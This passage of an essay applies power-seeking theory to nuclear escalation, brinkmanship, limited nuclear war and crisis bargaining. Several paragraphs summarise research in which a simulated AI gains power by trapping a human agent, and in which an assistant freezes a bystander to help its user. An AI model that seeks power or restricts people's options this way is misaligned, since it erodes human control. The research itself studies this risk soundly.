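Hardly any step on a real escalation ladder adds options without removing others. An attack that kills people removes every future in which they are alive, whatever else it makes possible. Tarsney tries looser definitions of a wider range of options that, like Turner and colleagues' theorems, allow outcomes to swap labels, but many pairs of positions still cannot be ranked. He then proves that no complete ranking could adequately compare positions by the options they leave open.

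The proof compares two positions, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely. In the second, the agent can make one outcome three times as likely as any other, giving it a probability of 1/4 and each of the rest 1/12. Suppose one agent is easy to please and values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, while another is hard to please and values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0.

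| What the position allows | Expected utility if easy to please | Expected utility if hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling out one outcome | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Making one outcome three times as likely as any other | 0.92 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent prefers the first position and the other agent prefers the second. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals cannot predict which position it will choose, so any ranking that covers every pair of positions will fail to predict some choices.

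Crises often present a choice between two kinds of power. Staying on a low rung is somewhat like the power to rule out an outcome, if it keeps nuclear war very unlikely. Climbing is more like the power to favour an outcome, because it may improve the chance of winning a province while making several other things worse. A government that can live with almost anything except nuclear war will stay low, while one that regards every future without the province as a failure will climb. Both are seeking power in a reasonable sense, so the arguments for climbing and for restraint may each be right about a different kind of government.

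The obvious remedy is to find out what the agent wants. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies how people lose control to an AI adviser. It says the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems is that they assume a spread of goals, and it measures a person's power against that person's own goals. Crisis analysts can often do something similar, because governments announce some of their aims and reveal others through their actions.

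### The temptation of near-absolute power

Agents with different goals agree again about the value of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever it wants. Since expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He expects such power to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

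He contrasts this with a world of many powers, where even the strongest cannot hope for anything like absolute control. Seeking power there is usually dangerous, and it closes off some desirable futures, such as a quiet private life. In such a world, we can predict little about what an agent will do from the fact that power is useful for most goals.

A disarming first strike is the step on the escalation ladder closest to a bid for absolute power. If a government could destroy its only serious rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, nobody could effectively resist it afterwards. But the attack would have to be almost perfect, because a single surviving launcher might be enough to destroy a city. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. To raise that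 to 90 per cent, the attacker needs a 99.9 per cent chance against each launcher. Real launchers do not survive or fail independently, but this gives the attacker little reassurance, because one warning could save many of them.

Even a completely successful strike would not give the attacker absolute power, because other countries would remain and would have a new reason to arm themselves and band together. The attacker also could not bring about any future that included the people it had killed. The gain in power alone would therefore make the strike tempting only if the attacker were nearly sure of success, expected little opposition afterwards and cared little about the futures it would destroy.

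Scruples are another reason for doubt. A government may refuse to kill millions of people, just as Thorstad refuses to rob a bank. Tarsney accepts that an agent may dislike seeking power for its own sake, but replies that if we know nothing about the agent, a dislike of power is no more likely than a taste for it, so the general tendency could remain. This reply is reasonable for an agent we know nothing about, but much weaker for a government with laws, voters and a history.

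In an ordinary crisis, a side stands to gain far less by climbing. The government with the ruined border post might get the camp closed and make its neighbour more cautious. It would still face that neighbour, the neighbour's allies and several stronger countries. Tarsney's results give little reason to expect it to climb for the sake of power, though it may climb for some other reason.

### When waiting destroys options

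A declining side can't count on keeping what it has by holding back, although the case for restraint usually depends on that assumption. Waiting looks safe to an outsider, but the side's leaders may see it as a slow surrender. They may fear that they could win a war now but not in five years, and so start a preventive war to avoid fighting later from a weaker position. A pre-emptive attack is different because it responds to an attack that the leaders think is about to happen.

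In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off the exports that supplied most of Japan's oil. Every month of waiting used up fuel that the Japanese navy would need in a war, while American shipyards were building a much larger fleet. Japan attacked in December. Its leaders were right that the option to fight was disappearing, but it was a poor option, and using it led to defeat and occupation. Withdrawing from China in return for oil would have been humiliating, but would probably have left Japan with far more choices than it had in 1945.

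The prospect of losing an option is a good reason to act quickly only if the option is worth having and leaders are right that their state is losing ground to a rival. If the rival's growth would have stalled anyway, a preventive war gives up a position that the state could have kept.

### The losing side's nuclear gamble

A side that is losing a war may have only days to act. Lieber and Press (2015), in *Preventing Escalation During Conventional Wars*, argue that a weak nuclear-armed state fighting the United States would have rational grounds to threaten or use nuclear weapons early, to force a ceasefire before its army collapsed. Its leaders would be fighting for their lives even if American officials called the war limited. After losing to the United States, Manuel Noriega of Panama was imprisoned and Saddam Hussein of Iraq was hanged. American-backed Libyan rebels beat and shot Muammar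 Qaddafi. A smaller defeat could also be fatal if it destroyed the security forces that protected the regime from a coup.

Lieber and Press imagine a war in Korea in which American and South Korean troops start to advance north. The North Korean government could begin with a threat, explode a weapon harmlessly over the sea, or strike an American air base in Japan. It would then demand a ceasefire and threaten to destroy half a dozen Japanese cities. At each stage, the damage North Korea could still do matters most.

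The American president would have no good reply. If he accepted the ceasefire, he would show other weak states that nuclear threats work, and allies might lose faith in American protection and build their own weapons. A nuclear attack on the North Korean leadership could kill hundreds of thousands of civilians, and the explosions needed to reach deep bunkers would spread fallout over South Korea and perhaps Japan. The attack might also miss weapons North Korea had already dispersed. He could continue toward Pyongyang with conventional forces, but this would not remove the threat to Japanese cities.

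Here the losing side leaves the winner with only bad replies, the reverse of the argument for dominance, in which the stronger side does this to its opponent. The winner's conventional superiority partly causes this, because it removed the weaker state's other ways to survive. Bombing command posts and communications helps to win a conventional war quickly, but it also convinces the enemy's leaders that they have very little time.

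Lieber and Press point out that NATO once planned to do much the same. For most of the Cold War, the alliance thought it could not stop the Soviet bloc's armies with conventional forces alone, and intended to use nuclear weapons to force a halt. They also see evidence of such strategies in North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. These examples show that states prepare for the gamble, but they are weaker evidence that states would take it. A plan meant to frighten an enemy works best if it looks more certain than it is, and no losing state has yet used a nuclear weapon to force a ceasefire.

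The answer also depends on whose options we count. A dictator who expects to be executed has almost no options left, so by the formula above he should accept nearly any risk, even though his country may still have many. Panama and Iraq both survived the fall of their leaders, and neither country would have gained from a nuclear exchange on its leader's behalf. Even a successful gamble might not save the regime for long, since Lieber and Press think North Korea would end up completely isolated and perhaps close to collapse.

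### What a side can learn by waiting

Economists, however, have a well-developed argument for delay. Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, explains that a firm should put a value on waiting when it is unsure of the future, cannot fully undo its investment and can postpone it. A military attack usually meets the first two conditions, but the third is harder to meet because a rival may act first.

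Weeds shows that even with a rival, each side may prefer to wait if moving first brings only a brief advantage and the other will quickly copy the move. She compares this to a long-distance race, where runners stay in a pack for most of the way because anyone who breaks away early will only make the others speed up. India's Cold Start looks like a case where moving first brought no lasting advantage, since Pakistan answered it with the Nasr missile.

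A small model can combine the value of waiting with the danger that the window closes. Suppose a side can climb now, or wait a month and find out for certain whether the climb would end in disaster. There is a chance h that the opportunity will disappear in the meantime. Using S, C, B and p as before, with C as the value of staying put, the side should wait if:

p × (C − B) > h × (1 − p) × (S − C)

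The left-hand side is the expected loss avoided by learning of a disaster in time. The right-hand side is the expected loss from the window closing on a climb that would have worked. If the risk of disaster is 5 per cent, S is 0.9 and B is 0, the comfortable side, with C at 0.8, should wait unless the chance of the window closing is above 42 per cent. The desperate side, with C at 0.2, should climb at once if that chance is above 1.5 per cent.

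The numbers are invented, and a month of waiting rarely reveals so much. If it reveals less, both sides have less reason to wait. But the gap between 42 and 1.5 per cent shows why one government might stay calm and another attack when both face the same closing window. Tarsney's framework supports the same conclusion, since getting information never narrows the range of lotteries an agent can choose from if the agent gives up nothing to get it. In a crisis, a government usually has to give something up for information, and the losing side gives up the most.

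Formal models of war also give some support to delay. *The Risk of War* (Gauthier, 2024) analyses two countries that share a valuable resource whose price fluctuates randomly. One can seize it, and the other can then go to war over it. Both are inclined to pre-empt, yet war may be put off indefinitely. *Energy Real Options as a Predictor of War* (Gauthier, Chevallier and colleagues, 2025) treats wars as investment decisions and finds that adding energy prices improves forecasts of war in data going back to 1925. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that leaders reason this way. Expensive oil could make war more likely simply by making oilfields more worth seizing, and fear of war can push up prices.

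### Is one side's gain the other's loss?

If climbing widens one side's options, it may do so by narrowing the other's. Power need not come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would each give way if another suggested something different. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person can be sure of an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it.

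In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) tested this in an early set of experiments with two simulated agents in a maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. They calculated a version of POWER for each agent at every pair of positions. Although the agents had unrelated goals, positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. For example, the human had less POWER when the AI stood at a junction, where the AI had more ways to go.

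Harris and Suo then forbade the agents to occupy the same square, so that one could block the other. The rule reduced the conflict between them when both were short-sighted, because each did better by keeping its distance, but made it worse when both were far-sighted. The AI had the most POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to trap it there.

In reply to a reader, Harris added that the AI valued being able to block the corridor but preferred keeping its own freedom of movement to actually blocking it. A government with escalation dominance is in a similar position, because it can do better by holding a threat than by carrying it out. The comparison is limited because the human agent learned its strategy before the AI arrived and never changed it, whereas a government in a crisis would notice that it was about to be trapped.

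Newer experiments let both agents respond. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) joined two pendulums with an elastic cord. Each pendulum acted to increase its own empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's own actions can affect its future. When one had a much stronger motor, it usually swung itself upright and held the weaker one down. When the motors were similar, both could end up upright, although each then generally had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated a weak partner.

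Whether one agent loses also depends on what the other is trying to do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an AI assistant to help one simulated person on a small grid while a bystander pursued its own goals. In one version, the assistant could move any box on the grid and freeze the bystander for three turns. The bystander lost empowerment in 96 of 100 layouts when the assistant tried to help the person reach a particular goal, but in 27 when it tried to increase the person's empowerment instead.

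Yang and colleagues suspect that the second assistant had little reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations assumed the bystander would move at random. That would explain the result without assuming that agents that want options are less inclined to take them from others than agents with a fixed goal. Governments do not think their rivals move at random, so they might well try to restrict their rivals' options.

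Yang and colleagues also told the assistant to increase the combined empowerment of the person it was helping and the bystander. In about half of the 106 layouts where the bystander had been losing out, the bystander now ended up better off, and the rest showed no significant effect. However, the person being helped achieved less. A government that gave weight to its neighbour's options would probably achieve less too, and might have to leave the road open and accept less than it could have taken by force.

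## What is lost when a nuclear threshold is crossed?

A dispute over a road usually leaves both governments in existence, whoever wins. If both have nuclear weapons, they have to consider that the dispute might escalate past the "no nuclear use" threshold on Kahn's ladder. Strategists have long treated crossing that threshold as different in kind from the steps below it. If they are right, an agent that values its options should evaluate that step separately from every other rung, even if escalation has gone well so far.

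### Why the first use stands apart

The size of the explosion does not explain the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. In the 1960s the US Army had a small nuclear weapon, the Davy Crockett, with a force of only 10 or 20 tons of TNT. The most powerful conventional bomb the United States has dropped in combat, in Afghanistan in 2017, had a force of about 11 tons. A day of conventional bombing can easily do more damage than the smallest nuclear weapons.

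In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explains that enemies at war can seldom negotiate limits, so they tend to settle on ones that both can recognise without discussion. His example is poison gas in the Second World War. Everyone could understand a rule of "no gas", whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, which the two sides had no way to answer together. "No nuclear weapons" is the same kind of rule, and both sides would usually know very quickly if someone had broken it.

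A side that breaks the rule against using nuclear weapons has to find another limit. Kahn's ladder has three more thresholds above first use, ending with the decision to attack cities, but they are harder to recognise in the middle of a war. On a radar screen, a missile aimed at a naval base looks much like one aimed at the port city around it. Sparing the enemy's homeland is a clearer limit. It might have held between the United States and the Soviet Union, because they expected to do much of their fighting in Germany, though it would not have protected the Germans. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan could hardly use this limit.

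The first use would also end the record of non-use in war that has held since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. A government that holds back can still break this record later, but no government can restore it once it is broken. First use is therefore irreversible by the definition used here, even if the weapon explodes over empty sea and kills nobody. Apart from any damage to its reputation, the government that used the weapon could no longer threaten to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and could only threaten to use more.

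### Threats that leave something to chance

When each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack, neither can believably threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because that would be suicide. Schelling's solution was what he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A government can believably threaten to start something smaller, such as a blockade or a limited war, that could escalate to nuclear war against its leaders' wishes. For example, an officer might misread a warning screen, or a submarine captain who has lost contact might act on old orders. Once the smaller conflict begins, the opponent is in the same danger and may back down to end it. Coercing an opponent by raising this shared risk is called brinkmanship.

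In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2003) describes two ways to make a nuclear threat credible. One is brinkmanship. The other, which has received much less attention, is to make a limited attack on something the enemy values, perhaps a single city, and threaten more. The enemy still has most of its cities to lose, so it has strong reasons to give in and to avoid an all-out reply.

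Brinkmanship frightens an opponent only if leaders might lose control, but limited strikes work only if leaders keep control, because an enemy that expects annihilation anyway gains nothing by giving in. A government therefore can't rely fully on both. A government that uses brinkmanship accepts a small chance of losing all its future options, while one that launches a limited strike is certain to destroy some of them and hopes to keep the rest.

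Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike it will accept to prevail. This is the break-even risk from Tarsney's gamble, with backing down as the safe choice and a nuclear attack as the bad outcome. With the same invented values, a government that can tolerate backing down will accept a risk of up to 11 per cent, and one that can hardly bear it will accept up to 78 per cent.

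If both governments know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis. The less resolute one would have to back down eventually, so it backs down at once to avoid the danger in between. Brinkmanship crises happen only when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Even then, Powell stresses, governments raise the risk reluctantly, because at every stage they must choose between quitting and holding on a little longer, and they dislike both.

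Powell's analysis of missile defence shows how a state can gain freedom of action but become less safe. If the United States could shoot down some of an enemy's missiles, losing control would be less catastrophic and American resolve would rise. A weaker nuclear state would then be more likely to back down, which would give the United States somewhat more freedom of action. But the United States would also push harder in a crisis. Powell concludes that unless the defences are extremely effective, they will probably raise the risk that nuclear weapons strike the United States.

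Resolve may also change during a crisis. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, argue that chance becomes leverage partly because leaders differ in risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience. A prime minister who has barely slept for a week may accept a risk she would have refused on the first day, or back down from one she had been ready to take.

### How the risk adds up

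Suppose that each rung a side climbs carries a 5 per cent chance that events will get out of control, regardless of what happened on earlier rungs. The chance of climbing n rungs safely is then 0.95^n. The total risk is about 23 per cent for five rungs and about 40 per cent for ten. A government willing to accept a total risk of 11 per cent should climb two rungs at most, while one willing to accept 78 per cent could climb 29.

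However, a government that has climbed nine rungs no longer faces a 40 per cent risk. It has survived most of that risk, and the next rung adds only another 5 per cent, which is below even the lower of the two limits. If it believes each time that one more push will make the opponent quit, it may climb all ten rungs, although it would have refused the whole climb at the start. A cabinet that decides its moves one day at a time may well make this mistake, which an agent can avoid by comparing complete routes in advance.

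The total also does not show which rungs are most dangerous. Suppose the first four rungs carry a risk of only 1 per cent each, but the fifth, the first use of a nuclear weapon, carries 20 per cent. The total for five rungs is again about 23 per cent, but a side can climb four rungs at a total risk of about 4 per cent and then stop. Whether an agent that values options can accept the risk of the lower rungs depends on which ladder is more realistic, and nobody has the data to tell. Nuclear-armed states have fought few direct wars with each other, and none of those wars has crossed the nuclear threshold. The risk of a real step also depends on the steps before it, because forces already on alert have less time to check the next false alarm.

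### When a fast war is safer than a slow one

The risk of nuclear war may depend less on how many rungs a side climbs than on how long it stays on them. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models this idea. A defender holds something that a challenger wants, such as a province, and decides how strong to make its conventional army. The challenger then decides whether to challenge. If it does, the defender gives up the province or fights. Neither side cares enough about the province to start a nuclear war on purpose, but a conventional war can turn nuclear by accident.

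Let w be the defender's chance of winning the conventional war. The war can end at any moment in a nuclear exchange, at a rate r, or in a conventional victory, at a rate a/(w(1 − w)), where a is a constant. The conventional rate is high when one side is much stronger, because lopsided wars end quickly. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is:

r × w(1 − w) / (r × w(1 − w) + a)

If r is 0.2 and a is 1, an evenly matched war has a 4.8 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. The chance is only 1.8 per cent if the defender has a 90 per cent chance of either winning or losing. As a weak defender builds up its army, a war therefore becomes more likely to end in a nuclear exchange until the two sides are evenly matched, and less likely if the defender keeps building.

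To deter the challenger, the defender has to be strong enough to make war a bad bargain for the challenger, and also strong enough to be willing to fight. If the two sides have the same costs and value the province equally, both conditions depend on one quantity:

x = aV/(c + rN)

V is the value of the province, c is the loss from conventional fighting per unit of time, and N is the loss from a nuclear exchange. War is not worthwhile for the challenger if w is at least x, and the defender is willing to fight if w is at least 1 − x. The table uses invented values, with a = 1 and c = 2, to compare a world without nuclear weapons with one in which rN = 0.5.

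| Value of the province to each side | Chance of winning the defender needs without nuclear risk | Chance of winning it needs with nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

When neither side values the province much, the challenger can count on the defender's reluctance to fight. Nuclear risk increases that reluctance, so the defender needs a stronger army to be believed. When both sides value the province highly, the defender would fight anyway, and nuclear risk helps the defender by frightening the challenger. Schram suggests that West Germany fit the second case and that many Cold War disputes outside Europe were closer to the first.

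Schram finds that nuclear risk makes wars rarer, but may make the remaining ones more aggressive and decisive. A defender that has to fight wants to finish quickly, so it may send much less force than it otherwise would, or much more, depending on which ends the war sooner. An earlier model, in Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), predicted only restraint. In that model, a challenger uses less military power the more likely it is that the defender is the more resolute side. Schram thinks Powell's model fits the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999 but not the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when 30,000 troops surrounded Budapest and defeated the revolution in about eight days.

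Hungary is weak evidence for the theory. Soviet leaders worried that the crisis might lead to a confrontation with the West, but they also wanted to keep control of their empire, and that alone could explain why they wanted a quick victory. Schram's model also omits the danger that a very heavy attack or a rushed decision might itself set off a nuclear war, a problem Schram leaves to future research. In the Korean war that Lieber and Press imagine, a fast conventional victory drives the losing government to use nuclear weapons. Schram's model excludes that case because it covers only wars in which neither side's survival is at stake.

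Within those limits, the model gives a government some reason to jump several rungs at once. If it is going to fight over a province anyway, it may keep more options open by ending the war in a week than by fighting an evenly matched opponent for a year on a lower rung.

### More choices or less left to chance

An agent in a brinkmanship crisis has to choose between keeping the contest open and knowing how it will end. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow shows that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to favour both. He imagines an agent that gives each possible future a random value, independent of the others. In a single decision between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, but with three or more acts, it is more likely to choose some than others.

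One tendency is to leave less to chance. The expected value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, and an average of random numbers usually falls near the middle. An act with one certain outcome is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst on the list. If the random values follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.32 for ten equally likely outcomes.

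The other tendency is to favour actions that leave more choices later. Suppose someone offers the agent ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. On the first day, it compares that day's prize with the best of the nine to come. Waiting is better for nine in ten of the goals the agent might have.

In brinkmanship, a government may have to give up some control over the outcome to keep its options open. If it backs down, it knows roughly what it will get but has no more choices to make in that quarrel. If it raises the risk instead, it can still decide later whether to stop or go on, but it leaves more to chance, and its leverage depends on that added risk.

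In a small example, an agent faces a ladder of ten rungs, with a 5 per cent risk on each, and decides in advance how many to climb before quitting. It has eleven plans, from climbing none to climbing all ten. If every plan were equally likely to be the best, backing down at once would be best for 9 per cent of random goals. On Gallow's assumptions, the figure rises to about 13 per cent, because backing down is the only plan with a certain outcome. For the other 87 per cent of goals, climbing at least one rung is better, so in this example the preference for later choices is much stronger than the preference for a certain outcome.

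Gallow makes a similar point with Russian roulette. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random goals that commits itself to a plan is much more likely to pull the trigger than to take the safe option, so a preference for having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival.

As in the POWER examples, destruction has no special status under random goals, but a government that considers it the worst possible outcome would climb the ladder only if it expected to gain something. The counting problem applies here too, so it matters whether the rungs above the nuclear threshold offer real choices or mostly lead to the same ruin. That depends on whether anyone could control a nuclear war.

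### Could a nuclear war stay limited?

Those who think a war could stay limited after nuclear use start with what leaders would want. After one nuclear explosion, both governments would still have nearly everything to lose. Warden (2018) explains in *Limited Nuclear War* that states accept limits in war to show that their aims are limited and to keep the likely losses acceptable. His examples include fighting between China and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan. These cases show that nuclear-armed enemies can fight and stop, although no one used a nuclear weapon in them.

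Leaders may also have political reasons to hold back. *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink* (Costlow, 2024) examines why they might avoid using nuclear weapons during a conventional war, or try to limit a nuclear war that has begun. Because these reasons differ between governments, Costlow recommends studying each adversary's reasons and making threats that strengthen them.

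Supporters of limited nuclear options also argue that refusing to plan for a small nuclear war makes a large one more likely, because it leaves a president no limited way to respond. Costlow (2023) quotes Kahn's suspicion that many in the West were guilty of "the worst kind of wishful thinking" about deterrence. In *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options*, Colby complains that American forces are better suited to massive retaliation than to careful, controlled strikes.

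Cold War politicians on both sides had elaborate plans for limited nuclear war in Europe but concluded that any use of short-range nuclear weapons would risk a catastrophic exchange, according to the Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank that questions this conclusion. The peace that followed doesn't show who was right, because they never tested their belief.

The case against control is mainly that leaders might be unable to limit a nuclear war even if they wanted to. In *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981), the Australian strategist Desmond Ball examined the equipment the superpowers would need to fight a limited nuclear war, including command posts, warning radars, satellites and radio links. Much of it was more fragile than the weapons themselves. For example, a single explosion high above the atmosphere can damage electronics across a continent, and messages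 to submarines were slow and unreliable. Ball judged that control would probably break down after tens of strategic weapons had exploded, even if neither side deliberately attacked the other's command system. Militaries have replaced most of that equipment since 1981, but they now depend far more on satellites and computer networks, so it isn't clear that control would last longer today.

Ending the war would also require someone on each side who could order a ceasefire and whose forces would obey. A strike on the enemy's capital might kill everyone there who could do this. The surviving commanders might have the authority to fire their weapons but not to negotiate. An attack meant to win the war could therefore remove the attacker's option of stopping it.

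Fear of a surprise attack makes escalation even harder to control. In his RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and later in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked whether two rational enemies could reason their way into a war that neither wants, because each fears what the other fears. Suppose a government scores continued restraint by both sides at 0, a war that it starts at −60 and a war that the enemy starts at −100. It should attack only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If striking first would destroy much of the enemy's arsenal, the war it starts might score −20, and the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side has reason to raise its estimate of the danger. Both estimates would already be high after a first nuclear explosion.

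The Pentagon tested some of these ideas in June 1983 in a secret war game called Proud Prophet. The game lasted about two weeks and used real American war plans. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took part. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken's *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the American side made limited nuclear strikes to persuade the Soviet side to stop, and the Soviet side replied with a massive attack. The first exchanges of the simulated war killed half a billion people, and at least as many more would have died later from radiation and hunger.

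The Pentagon has released only a heavily censored report on the game, so outsiders cannot check why the Soviet team reacted as it did. Americans played the Soviet side and may have misjudged what Soviet leaders would do. One game is little evidence of how often limited strikes would fail, but it does show that well-informed officials, using their own government's plans, could lose control of a war they were trying to limit.

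The two arguments are partly about wars of different sizes. Leaders might well stop after one or two nuclear explosions, while they could still speak to each other and to their own forces. Ball's argument is strongest for a war with dozens of explosions. A government that uses one weapon to force a settlement may therefore still be able to end the war, but only if its frightened enemy stops too, and each further weapon makes it less likely that either of them can stop.

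### The crises in which the threshold closes most options

The effect of a first use also depends on the crisis in which it happens. Political scientists have proposed sorting nuclear crises by how much either side could gain from using nuclear weapons first, and by how well leaders can control escalation. A state has more to gain from first use if the enemy could destroy its small arsenal on the ground, or if its conventional army is too weak to stop an invasion. Leaders have more control if no one else can order a launch, if both sides know what would provoke a nuclear reply, if the fighting stays away from nuclear forces, and if the two governments can talk.

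| Kind of crisis | Gain from first use | Leaders' control | Main nuclear danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Small | Strong | Slight | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Large | Strong | A deliberate first use | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Small | Weak | Loss of control | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Large | Weak | Both | A future crisis between the United States and North Korea |

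In a stability-instability crisis, the nuclear threshold is so remote that both sides can move troops, threaten and even fight on a small scale without much fear of nuclear war. Schelling's kind of threat works badly here because it relies on that fear.

In a staircase crisis, the threshold is much closer, but both sides know where it is. In 1999, Pakistan let India know that it might use nuclear weapons if Indian forces pushed into its territory. India kept its army and air force on its own side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, even though this meant more Indian casualties. It still had enough freedom to drive most of the Pakistani troops back. If Pakistan had used a nuclear weapon, India would have lost that freedom at once, but the two governments had several ways to talk and might have been able to prevent further escalation.

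A nuclear explosion in a brinkmanship crisis would probably mean that someone had already lost control. The leaders might still want to stop, but they would have to regain control of their forces before they could choose anything.

Crossing the nuclear threshold closes most options in a firestorm crisis, where both sides have reason to strike early. North Korea might fire early because it fears losing its weapons, and the United States might attack early to destroy them. After the first nuclear use, each would have only minutes to decide whether more missiles were coming. Even the lower rungs of the ladder offer less freedom than they seem to, because either side could mistake a conventional air raid for the start of a disarming strike.

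A crisis can also change from one kind to another. The classification describes how much control leaders have before anyone uses a nuclear weapon, but the first explosion may destroy some of the radios, headquarters and people on which that control depends. A government that uses a nuclear weapon because the crisis looks manageable could therefore turn a staircase crisis into a firestorm. In 1999, Pakistan gave its commanders more freedom to launch than India did, which made its nuclear threat more believable but would also have made a nuclear war harder to stop.

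## Does climbing leave more or less room for a settlement?

A government that wants to stop a war short of victory needs terms that its enemy will also accept. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that such terms should nearly always exist. War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee the result would do better to agree on it beforehand. An explanation of a war between rational governments therefore has to show what kept them from a deal that both would have preferred, not just why a government might find war attractive. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that textbooks now generally treat war this way, as a failure of bargaining.

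### The settlements that beat war

In Fearon's model, sides A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them, such as a province. A settlement gives A a share x and leaves 1 − x for B. If they fight, A wins the whole province with probability p, and the war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. A can therefore expect p − c_A from war, and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both prefer a settlement to war when:

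p − c_A < x < p + c_B

These settlements make up the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, so there is room for a deal whenever war is costly to either side.

Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and war would leave each side worse off by 0.1. A expects 0.5 from war and refuses anything less. B expects 0.3, so it will concede up to 0.7. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

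The model assumes that the sides can divide the province as finely as they like. Fearon admits that some disputes don't look divisible, such as the quarrel over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. But governments can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or even draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using a lottery to share out construction contracts.

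### Why a more dangerous rung can leave more room

Now suppose the two sides climb to a rung where each would lose 0.4 by fighting, and A's chance of winning stays the same. A then expects 0.2 from war and B expects 0, so the range widens to 0.2 through 1.0. By this measure, climbing has quadrupled the room for a settlement.

The range grows only because war has become worse. Settlements at 0.3 and 0.9 were also possible on the lower rung, but one side would have refused each of them. A might now get a settlement above 0.7, but it might also have to accept one below 0.5. A shouldn't count every settlement in the range as its own option, because B would have to agree to it.

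The model also leaves out what each side lost while climbing, because it counts only the costs of the fighting still to come. If each side has already lost 0.3 and they settle at 0.6, A finishes with 0.3 and B with 0.1. Both would have done better under any settlement in the original range, which gave A at least 0.5 and B at least 0.3.

With a wider range, the two sides may also take longer to agree. By holding out for better terms, a side could gain at most 0.2 on the lower rung but up to 0.8 on the higher one. Both may therefore hold out longer on the higher rung, where each extra day adds to the risk that events get out of control.

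Escalation dominance moves the range without widening it. If an advantage raises A's chance of winning to 0.8, and each side would still lose 0.1 by fighting, the range moves from 0.5–0.7 to 0.7–0.9. Lake and Wan write that power affects who gets more from a settlement, but not how likely war is. A government with a better air force should expect better terms, as long as its neighbour agrees that it is better.

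Greater danger can make room for a deal even when A and its neighbour, B, disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. If each side expects losses of 0.1 from fighting, A insists on at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.5, so they fight. If each expects losses of 0.4, A will accept as little as 0.4 and B will concede up to 0.8, so a deal is possible again.

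Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would give the same odds, so a disagreement like this must come from something one side knows and the other doesn't. But Lake and Wan observe that a government that revealed a brilliant battle plan to persuade its enemy to give in could also help the enemy defeat the plan. Both sides also gain by exaggerating their strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other's claims. Strength is harder to fake in limited fighting, so a climb can also make room for a settlement by correcting one side's mistake, although the fighting itself does harm.

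### Giving up options to win a better deal

When both sides would accept any of several settlements, each would like to rule out the ones that favour the other. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows the buyer's limit is $20,000 and won't believe a claim that it is $16,000. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying it for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. If the seller can see that the bet is binding and has no other buyer, he has to take $16,000 or keep the house.

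The buyer got his price by limiting his own options. In Schelling's words, "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of a book he had not read on game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice).

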